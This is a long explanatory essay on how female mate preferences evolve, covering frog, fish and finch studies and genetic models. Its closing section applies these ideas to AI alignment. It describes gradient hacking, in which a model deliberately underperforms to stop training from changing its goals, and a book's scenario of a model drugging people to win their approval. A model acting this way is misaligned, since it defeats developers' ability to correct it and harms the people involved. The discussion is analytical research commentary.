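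To find out whether the tuning or the chuck came first, the team compared the túngara frog with *E. coloradorum*, a relative from Ecuador whose males never chuck. Tarano and Ryan (2002) report that the ears of *E. coloradorum* females respond best at 2.23 kilohertz, which is not significantly different from the túngara frog's tuning. A later comparison of eight species also found no sign that the ear had changed along with the preference. The tuning therefore seems to be older than the chuck, in which case it cannot have evolved for choosing among chucks.

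This evidence explains why females prefer deep chucks to high ones, but it does not show that females liked chucks before males made them. To test this, Ryan and Rand added three túngara chucks to recorded calls of *E. coloradorum* males and played them to *E. coloradorum* females, who preferred the altered calls. Ryan and Rand concluded that both species had inherited the preference from a common ancestor.

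Some biologists disliked the idea from the start. Ryan told Sridhar that colleagues at Cornell University saw it as an attack on adaptation. He disagrees, because the brain has many tasks besides mating and adaptations to any of them can affect what a female finds attractive.

### A challenge from the frog's relatives

A more serious objection came from new experiments. Ron (2008), in *The evolution of female mate choice for complex calls in túngara frogs*, tested females of three species whose males do not chuck, including *E. coloradorum*. Each female started in the middle of a dark arena, 80 centimetres from a speaker on either side. One speaker played a male call from her own species, and the other the same call with one túngara chuck added. Ron then combined the results with those of earlier experiments.

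| Frog | Do males chuck? | Females who chose the call with a chuck |
|---|---|---|
| *E. pustulosus* (túngara frog) | Yes | 3,135 of 3,662 |
| *E. petersi*, Yasuní | Yes | 13 of 15 |
| *E. petersi*, Puyo | No | 15 of 22 |
| *E. petersi*, La Selva | No | 11 of 18 |
| *E. coloradorum* | No | 11 of 20 |
| *Physalaemus enesefae* | No | 12 of 27 |
| *E.* sp. D (unnamed species) | No | 6 of 19 |
| *E. randi* | No | 5 of 19 |

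Only females of the two species whose males chuck significantly preferred chucks, and *E. randi* females significantly preferred calls without them. Ron's reconstruction of the family tree suggests that the common ancestor of the whole genus did not prefer chucks. It also suggests that the preference and the chuck arose in the same part of the tree, as one would expect if they evolved together, whether by Fisher's process or because chucks reveal good males.

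Ron's *E. coloradorum* females came from the same population as Ryan and Rand's, so the difference between the two results needs explaining. Ron points to the number of chucks. Adding one chuck raises the energy of an *E. coloradorum* call by 29 percent, but adding three nearly doubles it, and frogs tend to prefer more energetic calls of any kind. Ryan and Rand's females may have been responding to the extra energy. If so, the bias that chucks could exploit was a general preference for energetic calls rather than a specific preference for chucks.

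Ron's reconstruction is less secure than his conclusion that the earlier account "lacks support" might suggest. He had data on female preference for only about half the species in the genus. When he filled the gaps at random, the probability that the common ancestor preferred chucks was 0.485. For the smaller branch that contains the túngara frog and *E. petersi*, he estimated by one method that 81 percent of ancestral females would have chosen the chuck, so the preference could still have evolved before the chuck in that branch.

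Endler and Basolo had already warned against reading too much into such trees. If males evolve quickly to fit a bias, preference and ornament will appear at the same point on the tree even though the preference came first. A tight match between them is therefore not evidence against sensory bias, and a family tree will often fail to distinguish the theories.

Ron also found that the túngara frog's ear matches its own chuck rather poorly. The chuck's main frequency averages about 2.5 kilohertz, roughly 0.4 kilohertz above the ear's best frequency, while the plain whines of two species without chucks match their ears closely. This is a problem for the idea that females like chucks because chucks suit the ear. But the 1990 explanation of why they prefer deep chucks requires this mismatch, because a female whose ear matched the average chuck would have no reason to prefer a deeper one. The explanation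 for the preference for deep chucks has held up better than the explanation for why females like chucks at all.

### Swordtails and platyfish

In swordtails, small freshwater fish of the genus *Xiphophorus*, the lower edge of the male's tail fin extends into a long coloured spike called a sword. Platyfish belong to the same genus but have no swords. In 1990 Basolo attached plastic swords to male platyfish. Some swords were coloured like a real one and others were transparent, so every male carried the same burden. Female platyfish spent more time near males whose swords they could see. Basolo inferred that the preference had existed before swordtails evolved the sword.

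That inference assumes that the ancestors of platyfish never had swords. In 1994 Axel Meyer and two colleagues built a family tree from DNA and concluded that swords had appeared and disappeared repeatedly in the genus, and that its common ancestor may well have had one. If so, female platyfish might like swords because their ancestors chose males that had them. In 2013 Meyer and other colleagues published a tree of all the species, which again placed the origin of the sword at the base of the genus.

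Basolo replied to the first of these papers by testing a related genus, *Priapella*. No *Priapella* species has a sword, so the females are unlikely to have inherited a preference from sworded ancestors. When Basolo gave *Priapella olmecae* males artificial swords, the females preferred those males. Although the platyfish result no longer shows whether the preference or the sword came first, the *Priapella* result shows that the preference did, unless the ancestors of *Priapella* also had swords and lost them.

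Female green swordtails may prefer males that look big, rather than swords as such. In 1998, Gil Rosenthal and Christopher Evans showed females videos of males. The females favoured a male with a sword over the same male without one, but the difference vanished when the researchers enlarged the swordless male to the same total length. A sword may let a male look big with less growth than a larger body would need. A preference for apparent size would also explain why fish that had never seen a sword responded to one.

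### Crests and fallen fruit

Nancy Burley and Richard Symanski fitted artificial crests of different colours to male zebra finches and long-tailed finches, two Australian grassfinches that naturally have no crests. Females of both species preferred males with white crests, while red and green crests gave no such advantage. Male zebra finches have bright red beaks, so a simple rule that red is attractive would have predicted a different result. The experiment is good evidence that females can prefer an ornament their species has never produced. It is weaker evidence about where the preference came from, because nobody had already measured a bias in the finches' eyes or brains that would have predicted a preference for white crests. For that reason, it does not meet Basolo's fourth condition.

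Female guppies in Trinidad generally prefer males with large, bright orange spots. Helen Rodd and three colleagues found that this preference likely comes from an attraction to the orange fruits they eat, which fall into the streams. In 2002 the team offered guppies small coloured objects in the wild and in the laboratory. Adults of both sexes responded more to orange objects than to other colours, although no courtship was involved. The strength of this response differed between populations, and the differences accounted for 94 percent of the variation in how strongly females preferred orange males.

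That figure shows that the two responses are closely linked, but not which came first. Populations in which females strongly prefer orange males might come to approach anything orange as a side effect. Males also approached the objects, which fits an origin in feeding, but sons inherit their mothers' preference genes and so could show the same side effect. The feeding explanation is more likely because a plausible food exists.

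### Preferences in simple neural networks

All these experiments start with an existing bias. To study how such a bias could arise, the Swedish zoologists Magnus Enquist and Anthony Arak published simulations in 1993 using neural networks, programs that turn an input into an output through many adjustable connections. When Ryan presented his ideas in 1990, the biologist John Maynard Smith told him that Enquist had similar ones.

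In the simulations described in Down To Earth's *Turning on the sexually fastidious female*, the input represented a male bird with a tail of a certain length, and the strength of the output represented the female's response. Enquist and Arak made random changes to the connections and kept the networks that best distinguished males of their own species from other birds, much as natural selection would. They then showed the networks pictures they had not seen in training. The networks often responded more strongly to exaggerated males, such as those with longer tails, than to the males they had evolved to recognise. When Enquist and Arak let the males evolve too, male appearance changed to fit these hidden preferences.

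A much simpler network shows why this can happen. Suppose a female lantern finch sees a male's patch on a row of six light-sensitive cells. Males of her own species light up the first four cells, and males of a neighbouring species light up only the first two. Each cell has a weight, and she accepts a male if the weights of the lit cells add up to at least 1. With weights of 0, 0, 0.5 and 0.5 on the first four cells, she accepts males of her own species, which score 1, and rejects the others, which score 0.

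No male has ever lit the last two cells, so selection has had no effect on their weights. If both happen to be 0.3, a male with a patch six cells wide scores 1.6 and excites the female more than any male her species has produced. If both are −0.3, he scores 0.4 and she rejects him. Two populations can evolve to recognise the same males equally well and still react in opposite ways to a new one. Endler and Basolo list this among the main results of the real simulations. Much the same can happen in AI training. A reward model, which scores another model's outputs, may inherit biases from the data and models used to create it.

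In the toy network, exaggeration arises by chance, but in animals it may be more systematic. An animal rewarded for responding to one stimulus but not to a similar one often responds most strongly to a third that differs even more from the unrewarded one. Psychologists call this peak shift. For the same reason, a female that must avoid males with narrow patches may respond most strongly to patches wider than any she has seen.

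Marian Stamp Dawkins and Tim Guilford objected in 1995 that the networks were too simple to support general claims about animals. They said real recognition systems may behave differently in important ways, and the networks' response to exaggerated males may only superficially resemble peak shift. Endler and Basolo rejected this objection, arguing that if even the simplest network acquires preferences for traits it was never exposed to, a more complex network with more connections should acquire more of them.

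This reply is a convincing argument that hidden preferences exist. Any system that must sort a limited set of cases will also respond somehow to cases outside the set, and selection has not acted on those responses. But the reply does not answer the objection about direction. The claim that brains tend to prefer exaggerated males in particular depends on brains generalising as the networks did, and only experiments on animals can show whether they do.

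### How arbitrary is a by-product?

Sensory bias easily produces an uninformative preference. If a female guppy likes orange because she eats orange fruit, her attraction to a male's orange spots gives her no information about him. But a preference that comes from sensory bias can still be informative. The female túngara frog's ear did not evolve to measure males, yet her preference for deep chucks leads her to larger males. Endler and Basolo add that a female can benefit from choosing a conspicuous male even if he is no better than the rest, because she finds him sooner and spends less time exposed to predators.

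This view differs most clearly from Fisher's process in what it lets biologists predict. Endler and Basolo argue that habitat, the physics of signals and the workings of the nervous system can explain why a male is blue and green or sings at particular frequencies, whereas models like Lande's, and models in which ornaments indicate quality, cannot. Ryan told Sridhar about a review that compared the main frequency of male calls with the tuning of female ears across a number of frog species. He recalled that one accounted for about 80 to 85 percent of the variation in the other. Part of that match may exist because ears evolved to fit calls. Predictions from the ear alone can also fail badly, as they did for *E. randi*, whose females rejected the chuck although it should have stimulated them more. Ron concluded that how the brain processes the sound also matters.

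The theory is less definite about path dependence. The same bias can favour different male traits in different lineages. Even if the finches on all twenty islands respond to red, males might have a red throat on one island and a red tail on another, depending on which mutation came first. The preference itself could also differ wherever selection left the response open, as in the last two cells of the toy network. Endler and Basolo also allow for biases that arise by mutation, have no function and persist because nothing selects against them. The theory therefore allows for some accident, but mainly in responses that the senses' other tasks do not determine.

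The theory gives the least support to the idea that preferences are unconstrained. A female cannot prefer a call that she cannot hear, and her way of comparing males can limit how far an ornament grows. Female túngara frogs judge the number of chucks by ratio, so two against one is an easier choice than six against five, and each further chuck gains a male less than the one before. In tests that Ryan describes, the ratio explained 84 percent of the variation in the strength of females' preference, while the absolute difference explained only 12 percent. The figures were similar for the frog-eating bats, at 74 and 8 percent, although the bats were choosing prey rather than mates. This suggests that comparing by ratio is a general feature of brains, and some acoustic preferences do recur across distantly related species. Preferences still vary greatly within such limits, which Ryan, in *A Taste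 for the Beautiful*, attributes to differences in how species and individuals sense the world.

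## The view that preferences track the quality of mates

The third explanation of mate preferences, which developed from Wallace's view, is that females prefer ornamented males because ornaments reveal something useful about them. Its supporters also argue against arbitrary preferences on theoretical grounds. Choosing a mate takes time and energy, and in the simplest models, a preference whose only benefit is attractive sons cannot persist if choosing even slightly reduces a female's survival or fertility.

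### Direct benefits

A direct benefit increases a female's own survival or the number of young she raises, and it doesn't depend on the male's genes. For example, males in better condition may be better parents and may be less likely to pass on venereal disease (Kokko, Jennions and Brooks, 2006, *Unifying and Testing Models of Sexual Selection*).

Suppose lantern finch males who find plenty of food grow wider patches and also bring more food to the nest. A female who picks a wide-patched mate then raises more chicks. Her preference spreads even if the male was just lucky to settle near a good berry bush and his sons inherit none of his success. The preference grows stronger until the extra food from a better male no longer outweighs the effort of finding him.

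Direct benefits are among the least controversial explanations of mate choice, because selection acts on the preference itself. Kokko and her co-authors describe how such a benefit can disappear. Males with longer tails are better mates at first, but tails then evolve to be so long that the harm to parental care cancels the original benefit. If the preference doesn't lower a female's fitness, it can persist even though she can no longer use the ornament to judge which male will help her more.

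In many of the species with the most extravagant ornaments, including peafowl, males give females nothing but sperm. If peahens benefit from choosing a mate, it is probably mainly through the genes their chicks inherit.

### Why weak males do not cheat

If females prefer males with good genes, a male with poor genes would benefit from looking as if he had good ones. In 1975 the Israeli biologist Amotz Zahavi proposed that ornaments are reliable signs of good genes because they are a burden, an idea he called the handicap principle. A male who survives despite a heavy train shows that he has strength to spare.

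Zahavi argued for the handicap principle in words, and some early mathematical models failed to confirm it. Kirkpatrick titled a 1986 paper "The handicap mechanism of sexual selection does not work". Kokko and colleagues trace most such disagreements to different assumptions, for example about how a male's quality affects his display.

In 1990 the British biologist Alan Grafen published a model in which the principle does work. Males differ in a quality that females cannot see. Each male's level of display depends on his quality, and females infer his quality from his display. Grafen showed that a stable outcome exists in which better males display more and females judge them correctly, if three conditions hold. Display itself must lower a male's fitness, being judged better by females must raise it, and a given increase in display must lower a better male's fitness less, relative to what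 he gains from it.

The third condition keeps the signal honest. Suppose each millimetre of patch brings a male finch enough matings for 0.2 extra chicks. A patch of *x* millimetres also makes him more likely to die before breeding, which reduces a strong male's offspring by an average of 0.01*x*² chicks and a weak male's by twice as many.

| Width of patch | Net gain of a weak male, in chicks | Net gain of a strong male, in chicks |
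|---|---|---|
| 5 mm | 1 − 0.5 = 0.5 | 1 − 0.25 = 0.75 |
| 10 mm | 2 − 2 = 0 | 2 − 1 = 1 |

The weak male does best with a 5 mm patch and the strong male with a 10 mm patch. A weak male could grow the wider patch, but the added risk of death would cancel any gain. Females can therefore rely on the patch even though nobody enforces honesty. If the patch reduced both males' survival equally, both would grow it to the same width, and females could not use it to tell strong males from weak ones.

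The strong male loses more in total, 1 chick against 0.5 for the weak male. But honesty depends on the loss from each additional millimetre, which is smaller for the strong male at any given width. For the same reason, the best males need not live longest. Kokko and her co-authors point out that they may invest so heavily in display that they end up in the worst condition and die soonest. A finding that ornamented males die young is therefore weak evidence against the handicap principle.

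### Condition and good genes

Biologists use "condition" to mean the resources a male has before he grows his ornament. If the ornament's size depends on condition, it can reflect everything that helped him gather those resources, including resistance to parasites and skill at finding food. Many studies have found that displays vary with condition. A gene for an ornamental patch may then work as a rule, such as "put a tenth of spare food into the patch", and males who follow the same rule will have different patches if their condition differs.

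If condition is heritable, females who choose wide patches have healthier chicks of both sexes. Genes for the preference then occur more often in the same birds as genes for good condition, and spread along with them. Like Fisher's process, this good-genes hypothesis relies on a genetic correlation, but the correlation links the preference to survival as well as to attractiveness.

The two processes are hard to separate. The sons of a healthy, wide-patched male inherit his attractiveness whether or not they also inherit his health, so Fisher's process also operates within the good-genes process. Kokko and her co-authors regard them as one process and suggest calling it the Fisher-Zahavi process. Ornaments would then range from those that also predict a great deal about health to those that predict only attractiveness, and only preferences for the latter would fail to track health.

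The good-genes explanation has its own difficulty, which biologists call the lek paradox. A lek is a place where males gather to display and females come only to mate. If every female chooses the males with the best genes, those genes should spread until all males carry them, leaving no genetic differences to choose between. One solution, proposed by Locke Rowe and David Houle in 1996, is that condition depends on so many genes that harmful mutations keep arising among them, and males never become equally good. Kokko and her co-authors considered the paradox far from resolved.

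### What a small cost does to an arbitrary preference

In Lande's basic model, choosing is free, and populations can settle anywhere on the line of equilibria. Real females may lose feeding time while they compare males, or meet a predator on the way. To include such costs, let *H* be the heritable variance of the preference and *c* the force of selection on it, just as *b* is the force of selection on the ornament. The equations become:

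change in *z* = (*Gb* + *Bc*)/2

change in *y* = (*Bb* + *Hc*)/2

Each trait now responds to selection on both traits. Unless their genetic correlation is perfect, both traits stop changing only when *b* and *c* are both zero. The old line of equilibria consists of the points where *b* = 0. Because *c* = 0 only at the preference that is best for the female herself, just one point on that line remains an equilibrium.

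In the stable finch example, *G* was 1 and *B* was 0.4, and the population settled at patches 5.9 mm wider than the best width for survival and an average ideal of 7.4 mm. Now let *H* = 4 and *c* = −0.001*y*, so that the cost grows as a female's ideal moves away from 0. The cost is mild: a female whose ideal is 7.4 mm raises about 2.7 percent fewer young than one whose ideal is 0. Even so, the only equilibrium is *y* = 0 and *z* = 0, and the population moves most of the way there within a thousand generations.

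The preference collapses because, on the line of equilibria, a choosy female's sons are no fitter than other females' sons, so choosing brings no benefit to offset even a tiny loss in her own fitness. Reducing that loss only delays the collapse. If the loss is ten times smaller, the decline takes roughly ten times as long.

A preference of zero means different things in different models. In the finch example, females with an ideal of 0 still choose mates, favouring the patch that is best for survival. *Sexual Selection and the Evolution of Costly Female Preferences* (Day, 2000) assumes instead that females favour males above or below the current average, and that they lose the least fitness by mating at random. In that model, females with a preference of zero do not choose at all.

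The remaining point need not be at zero. According to CSHL Press, even slight selection on the preference moves the population along the line to whatever preference is best for females, which will not generally be the one best for male survival. Suppose finches with an ideal of 3 mm are also the best at spotting berries. Then *c* is zero at *y* = 3, and patches end up 2.4 mm wider than is best for survival. Selection on the preference thus rules out most of the line but still allows for sensory bias and direct benefits.

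Evolution doesn't always settle when there is a cost, either. In the earlier runaway case, where *B* was 1.5, the only equilibrium under the same cost is unstable. The population keeps swinging past it, towards wide patches and then narrow ones, and each swing is larger than the last. Mead and Arnold report that other models with costly preferences produce cycles of a steady size, in which ornaments grow and shrink indefinitely.

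### How mutation can keep a costly preference alive

Andrew Pomiankowski, Yoh Iwasa and Sean Nee showed in 1991 that a preference that lowers the chooser's survival or fertility can last if mutation tends to make the ornament smaller. Such a bias is plausible because a complex ornament depends on many genes working together, so a random change is more likely to spoil it than to improve it.

Suppose mutation narrows the average finch's patch by 0.01 mm per generation, and everything else stays as before. For the patch to stay the same width, selection must widen it by the same amount, so *b* must stay above zero. Wide-patched males then always leave slightly more offspring than average, and a female who chooses one has slightly better sons, which can offset the disadvantages of choosing.

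The preference is at equilibrium when 0.4*b* = 4 × 0.001*y*, which gives *b* = 0.01*y*. The ornament is at equilibrium when (*b* − 0.0004*y*)/2 = 0.01. Together these give *y* = 0.02/0.0096, or about 2.1, and the formula for *b* then gives *z* = 1.25. Without the mutation term, *y* and *z* would both be 0.

| Generation | *z* and *y* with costly choice only | *z* and *y* with costly choice and biased mutation |
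|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5.9 and 7.4 | 5.9 and 7.4 |
| 500 | 1.6 and 1.8 | 2.3 and 3.3 |
| 1,000 | 0.4 and 0.4 | 1.5 and 2.3 |
| 2,000 | 0.0 and 0.0 | 1.3 and 2.1 |

The preference that remains is proportional to the mutation bias and inversely proportional to the fitness lost by choosing. If choosing reduced fitness by a tenth as much, the average ideal would settle at about 21 mm instead of 2.1 mm. Biased mutation therefore maintains extravagant ornaments only if choosing reduces fitness very little or the bias is strong. It also removes most of the freedom that Lande's line allowed. This population ends at the same point wherever it starts, so the preference is not path-dependent.

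Biologists disagree about whether this counts as Fisher's process. Erin Cameron, Troy Day and Locke Rowe argued in 2003 that it is a version of good genes. If the finches mated at random, biased mutation would keep the average patch 2 mm narrower than the width best for survival. Males with wider patches would then be healthier, and a female who began to choose them would have healthier sons.

Kokko and her co-authors reply with a different ornament, a crest that is best for survival when it is absent. No male can have a crest smaller than this optimum, so males with larger crests are never healthier. Mutation tends to spoil a large crest, and in their model this is enough to maintain a costly preference for it. They conclude that the dispute is largely about definitions. The finch example supports them in one respect, because at its equilibrium the average patch is already wider than is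 best for survival. A female who picks a male with an even wider patch therefore has sons who attract more mates but die sooner.

Day found that geographic variation can also maintain preferences. Suppose the best patch for survival is wide in the north of the finches' range and narrow in the south. Movement between the two regions keeps males in each from matching the local optimum. Selection therefore keeps pulling the ornament towards that optimum, and the preference with it, much as when mutation is biased. If any preference reduces females' survival or fertility, the average preference across the whole range in Day's model is zero, but females in some places prefer larger ornaments and those in others prefer smaller ones.

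### How strong is selection through offspring?

Both attractive sons and good genes favour the preference indirectly, through the genes that offspring inherit. The stronger this indirect selection is, the more a preference can reduce a female's own survival or fertility and still persist. Kirkpatrick and Barton (1997), in *The strength of indirect selection on female mating preferences*, derived a formula for its strength from measurable quantities. From the limited data available, they concluded that the force is "weak in absolute terms" and that direct selection on preferences may often matter more, but said that settling the question would take more data on both.

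Fry (2022), in *A reexamination of theoretical arguments*, sets out the formula for the good-genes case. The change in the average preference per generation, in standard deviations, is

½ × *ρ* × *r* × *h* × √*W* × *p*

Here *ρ* measures how closely females' preferences match the ornaments of their actual mates, and *r* is the genetic correlation between ornament and fitness. The other terms are the square root of the ornament's heritability (*h*), the genetic variance in fitness (*W*) and the heritability of the preference (*p*). The formula multiplies these terms, so one small value makes the product small. Kirkpatrick and Barton set *ρ* and *r* to 1, their maximum, and estimated that the change is unlikely to exceed 0.035 standard deviations per generation. If both were 0.3, the limit would fall to about 0.003.

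*The Intersexual Genetic Correlation for Lifetime Fitness in the Wild* points out that the benefit of choosing a successful male also depends on how well his genes do in daughters, who make up half of a choosy female's offspring. If the genes that make males successful do badly in females, the benefit shrinks.

Fry accepts the formula but disputes that 0.035 is small. Kirkpatrick and Barton had compared it with rates at which other traits evolve. When Fry recalculated those rates, the fastest group, mammals that had colonised new places within the past 300 years, averaged only 0.015 standard deviations per generation. Mammals since the last ice age averaged 0.00015. Indirect selection a hundred times weaker than the estimated limit would still produce faster change than that.

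Fry also rejects the argument that indirect selection must be weaker because it acts through a chain of imperfect correlations. Direct benefits also depend on such a chain, because the female has to choose accurately and the ornament has to predict the benefit. Fry cites a model by Iwasa and Pomiankowski in which males of higher quality provide both better genes and better care. If the heritability of quality is 0.2, genetic benefits shape the final preference more than care does whenever a male's quality matters less than a fifth as much to his mate's success as to his own. Males on a lek probably meet that condition easily, but males that provide a lot of care may not.

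This criticism greatly weakens the case against good genes, but it does less to defend purely arbitrary preferences. Fry agrees that Fisher's runaway is especially sensitive to fitness lost in searching for mates. In the model with good genes and care, a healthier mate still brings healthier offspring once evolution reaches equilibrium. In Lande's model, the benefit of attractive sons disappears at equilibrium unless something like biased mutation restores it.

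Weak selection can still maintain a preference if the selection against it is equally weak. At the finches' equilibrium with biased mutation, indirect selection raises the average ideal by only 0.004 mm per generation, and direct selection against the preference lowers it by the same amount. Kokko and her co-authors add that a change in female behaviour that barely reduces female fitness can have dramatic effects on males, whose success depends mainly on how many mates they get. They predict that preferences should do little harm to female fitness where females gain only genetic benefits, and can do more where females gain direct ones. Biologists had measured few of these harms.

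Fry thinks sensory bias, if anything, has the weakest theoretical basis of the three explanations. If red males make poor mates, selection can eventually remove the finches' preference for red mates while keeping their attraction to red food, as long as the genes for choosing food and mates are not identical. A harmful bias lasts only if something keeps the feeding response from reaching its own optimum. Fry's objection doesn't apply to a bias that does females no harm when they choose mates.

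### Arbitrary ornaments alongside informative ones

The models so far mostly follow one ornament at a time, and many of them assume that having a preference lowers a female's fitness. Henshaw, Fromhage and Jones (2022), in *The evolution of mating preferences for genetic attractiveness and quality*, simulated many ornaments together and assumed that females lose fitness only by searching for mates. A preference may not lower fitness if it uses senses that the animal already has, but finding and comparing males takes effort.

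Their simulated populations had 1,000 animals and usually ran for a million generations. Each animal carried genes for male investment in every ornament, female preferences for each one, female search effort and overall quality, meaning the ability to gather resources and use them. Males contributed no care or food. The ornaments were of three kinds:

- **Fisherian ornaments** depend on how much a male invests in them but not on his quality.
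- **Handicap ornaments** keep growing with investment, and a better male grows a larger one for the same loss of survival.
- **Indicator ornaments** also reflect quality, but they reach nearly full size after a small investment.

All three kinds evolved and often lasted for hundreds of thousands of generations, but some did so more often than others. In one set of 200 runs, each population had eleven ornaments that differed only in how strongly they depended on quality. Those that depended on it more were more likely to become exaggerated. In other runs, ornaments that stood out more to females' senses had a similar advantage, whether or not they reflected quality.

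The results depended most on how much searching reduced a female's fecundity. Fecundity fell by a fraction *km*², where *m* is the average number of extra males she examined and *k* sets the size of the loss. For a female who examined five extra males, the loss is 0.25 percent when *k* = 0.0001 and 25 percent when *k* = 0.01. When all the ornaments were Fisherian, females largely stopped searching once *k* rose above 0.0001, and ornaments stayed negligible. When all were handicaps, females still searched when *k* was as high as 0.01. Even without biased mutation in the ornaments, the benefit of attractive sons alone could make up for the loss from a little searching, but not from much.

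When five Fisherian and five handicap ornaments evolved together, both kinds became exaggerated even though searching for mates reduced females' fitness. The handicaps made it worthwhile for a female to examine several males, and favouring an arbitrary ornament as well required no extra searching. Henshaw and his co-authors describe the Fisherian ornaments as piggybacking on the others. A species can therefore have informative and uninformative preferences at once, and evidence that one of its ornaments reveals health does not show that the rest do.

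Having attractive sons contributed to selection on preferences even when the ornament indicated quality. In a simulation with a single handicap, selection on preference genes in females came from the genes' link with quality, while selection on them in males came from the mating success of sons. The two were similar in strength.

Henshaw and his co-authors built the link between ornament and quality into their model, so the model cannot show how often real ornaments have such a link. They also assumed that new ornaments appear only in males. In nature, daughters often grow a new ornament too, at least at first, and they expect this to hinder Fisherian ornaments most because the benefits of those ornaments are small.

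While no male had a given ornament, selection could not act on females' preference for it, so the preference drifted randomly. If the preference happened to be strong when the ornament appeared, the ornament could spread. A population's preference among several equally informative ornaments could therefore depend on chance, so a preference that tracks quality can still be path-dependent.

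## The view that arbitrary mate preferences support the orthogonality thesis

If chance can decide which ornament a species comes to prefer, selection can shape an animal thoroughly without determining what it wants. Some writers on AI take this, or evolution more generally, as a warning that developers might train a system until it is very capable and still have little control over its goals. That outcome would make the orthogonality thesis matter in practice, though it would not prove the thesis.

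### Runaway as local search

In *Is Fisherian Runaway Gradient Hacking?*, Kidd (2022) compares runaway selection with a possible failure of AI training. Developers train most models by gradient descent, which estimates how a small change to each of the model's internal numbers would affect its score, then adjusts all the numbers slightly to improve the score. A model with goals of its own might learn to interfere with this process, which researchers call gradient hacking. For example, it could perform worse whenever training began to change its goals, so that gradient descent would reverse the change.

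Kidd thinks runaway selection shows how local search, which tries only small changes to whatever already exists, could produce something similar to gradient hacking without any scheming. Kidd concludes that runaway selection is not itself gradient hacking, because no agent directs it, and peahens do not plan to protect their preference for long trains.

In Kidd's account, a long train may first have been an easily seen proxy for qualities such as agility and skill at finding food. Peahens who judged males by their trains could tell good males from bad ones before predators had killed off the bad ones. Once most peahens preferred long trains, a male with a slightly shorter train was safer but got fewer mates. Small reductions in length therefore failed to spread, even if much shorter trains would have helped the birds survive. Kidd calls sexual selection an "optimization demon", meaning a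 process that arises inside another optimizer and works against it.

The genetic models support this picture only under some conditions. Chance differences at the start have a large effect on the outcome in Lande's runaway case and in the two-gene simulations, but little effect in his stable case.

Kidd also leaves open whether the peahens' taste began as a useful proxy or as a random preference. The difference matters for AI because a developer who knows what training rewards and what the system can easily detect has some basis for predicting the system's goals if they begin as proxies, but much less if they begin as random preferences.

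One of Kidd's practical lessons is that the outer optimizer must exert more pressure than the one inside it. If predators were dangerous enough or food scarce enough, excessive plumage would disappear. Lande's equations support this for the ornament, but much less for the preference. Suppose survival selection pulls the lantern finches' patches back towards the best width four times as strongly as before, so that *b* = (*y* − *z*)/25 − *z*/25. The population with *B* = 0.4, which used to settle at patches 5.9 mm too wide and an average ideal of 7.4 mm, now settles at about 3.1 mm and 6.3 mm. The population with *B* = 1.5 no longer runs away and instead settles at 10 mm and 20 mm.

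Harsher conditions stop the runaway. In the stable population, they nearly halve the excess width of the males' patch but lower the females' ideal by only 15 percent. Anyone who judged the females' taste by the males' appearance would greatly overestimate how much their taste had changed. If AI goals worked the same way, penalising unwanted behaviour could suppress most of the behaviour while leaving most of the underlying preference intact.

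Kidd is cautious about carrying the comparison further. Gradient descent has no population whose members could come to share a preference, and it is probably less noisy than natural selection and less likely to get stuck.

### Would a cleverer bird choose differently?

Treating mate choice as a decision problem suggests that limited intelligence does not explain the peahen's preference for long trains. A more intelligent bird might not dismiss a long train as useless and pick a healthier male.

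Suppose one female lantern finch is a brilliant planner whose only final goal is to have many grandchildren. Half of the breeding males have red patches and half have yellow. Ninety percent of females accept only red males, and 10 percent accept only yellow ones. If the average breeding male fathers two chicks, a red male fathers 3.6 and a yellow male 0.4. Red patches also attract hawks, so only 80 percent of red sons live to breed, while all yellow sons do. A red son can then expect to father about 2.9 chicks (0.8 × 3.6), and a yellow son 0.4. Given her goal, the planner is right to pick a red mate, but only because other females like red, and she would have picked yellow if 90 percent of them had liked yellow.

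The advantage of red shrinks as red males become more common and compete for the same females. When they make up about 88 percent of breeding males, sons of either colour give their mother the same number of grandchildren. The planner then has no reason to prefer either colour, as on Lande's line of equilibria. Fewer sons would die if all the females switched to yellow together, but no female would gain by switching alone.

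One reply is that the planner should instead choose males for their "real" fitness and ignore any advantage they get from other females' tastes. But real fitness is hard to define, because red sons really do have more offspring as long as red males are scarce. A definition that left out everything to do with mating would leave out too much, since a male must at least be able to find females, and one who provides food or a nest site clearly contributes something. Plumage that makes a male's health easier to judge is a harder case, because it does not make him healthier but could save the female time and help her avoid mistakes.

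Another approach is to judge an ornament by its effect on the group. Ornaments are a burden, and one male's extra mates are another male's loss, so groups with less burdensome ornaments should outgrow the rest. But this test also counts against the horns males use to kill their rivals, even though killing a rival removes him from the competition whatever anyone prefers. The test also doesn't always favor one preference over another. If one group prefers red, an equally healthy group prefers yellow, and each shuns the few strangers who arrive from the other, then both preferences are stable and neither is better for its group.

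A male's success depends partly on what females prefer, so even a perfect optimizer would have no target independent of those preferences to return to. This is the strongest support that mate choice gives to the idea that optimization can leave goals undetermined, because it does not assume that the optimizer is weak or stuck.

The finch example is a poor match for the usual worry about AI. Developers generally have some idea of what they want from a system, and they worry that training will fail to pass it on and the system will come to want something else. The finches' preference for red could have been for another colour because no colour is the right one to prefer until the females have settled on one.

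### Yudkowsky and Soares on evolution and training

The best-known recent argument that training fails to give an AI model the goal it was trained for is in Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Yudkowsky co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which studies the risks of advanced AI, and Soares is its president. According to AI Frontiers' *Summary of “If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies”* (2025), they argue that developers grow AI models rather than design them, and that training rewards a model's behavior and shapes its goals only indirectly.

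Their main comparison is with human appetite. Early humans who found energy-rich food were more likely to survive, but selection gave them a liking for sweetness rather than a desire for calories. People later invented sucralose, which satisfies that liking without providing energy. In the same way, a model that developers train to win human approval might come to want something that merely accompanied approval during training. With more power, the model might find a better way to get what it wants, such as drugging people so that they express happiness.

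In his review, *If Anything Changes, All Value Dies?*, the economist Robin Hanson quotes the book at length. Yudkowsky and Soares call the link between what an AI was trained for and what it ends up caring about "complicated, unpredictable to engineers in advance, and possibly not predictable in principle". They also suggest that training might be chaotic enough for a second attempt to produce different preferences.

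The peacock is a minor example in these accounts of the book. AI Frontiers' summary gives its tail as an example of a trait that would have been very hard to predict from the rules of evolution and that exists partly by chance. Hanson mentions a liking for giant colourful tails alongside ice cream, sucralose and contraception. Neither account mentions runaway selection, and the argument they present does not depend on the peacock.

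Unlike the finches' taste for red, the human taste for sugar was informative, because sweetness predicted energy for early humans. It was also probably not path-dependent, since many distantly related animals like sugar. Someone who knew what early humans ate and what their tongues could detect might have predicted it, although a taste for sucralose would have been much harder to foresee. Because a preference can outlive its usefulness in this way, a goal can be unintended without being arbitrary. Most of Yudkowsky and Soares's argument requires only that goals be unintended.

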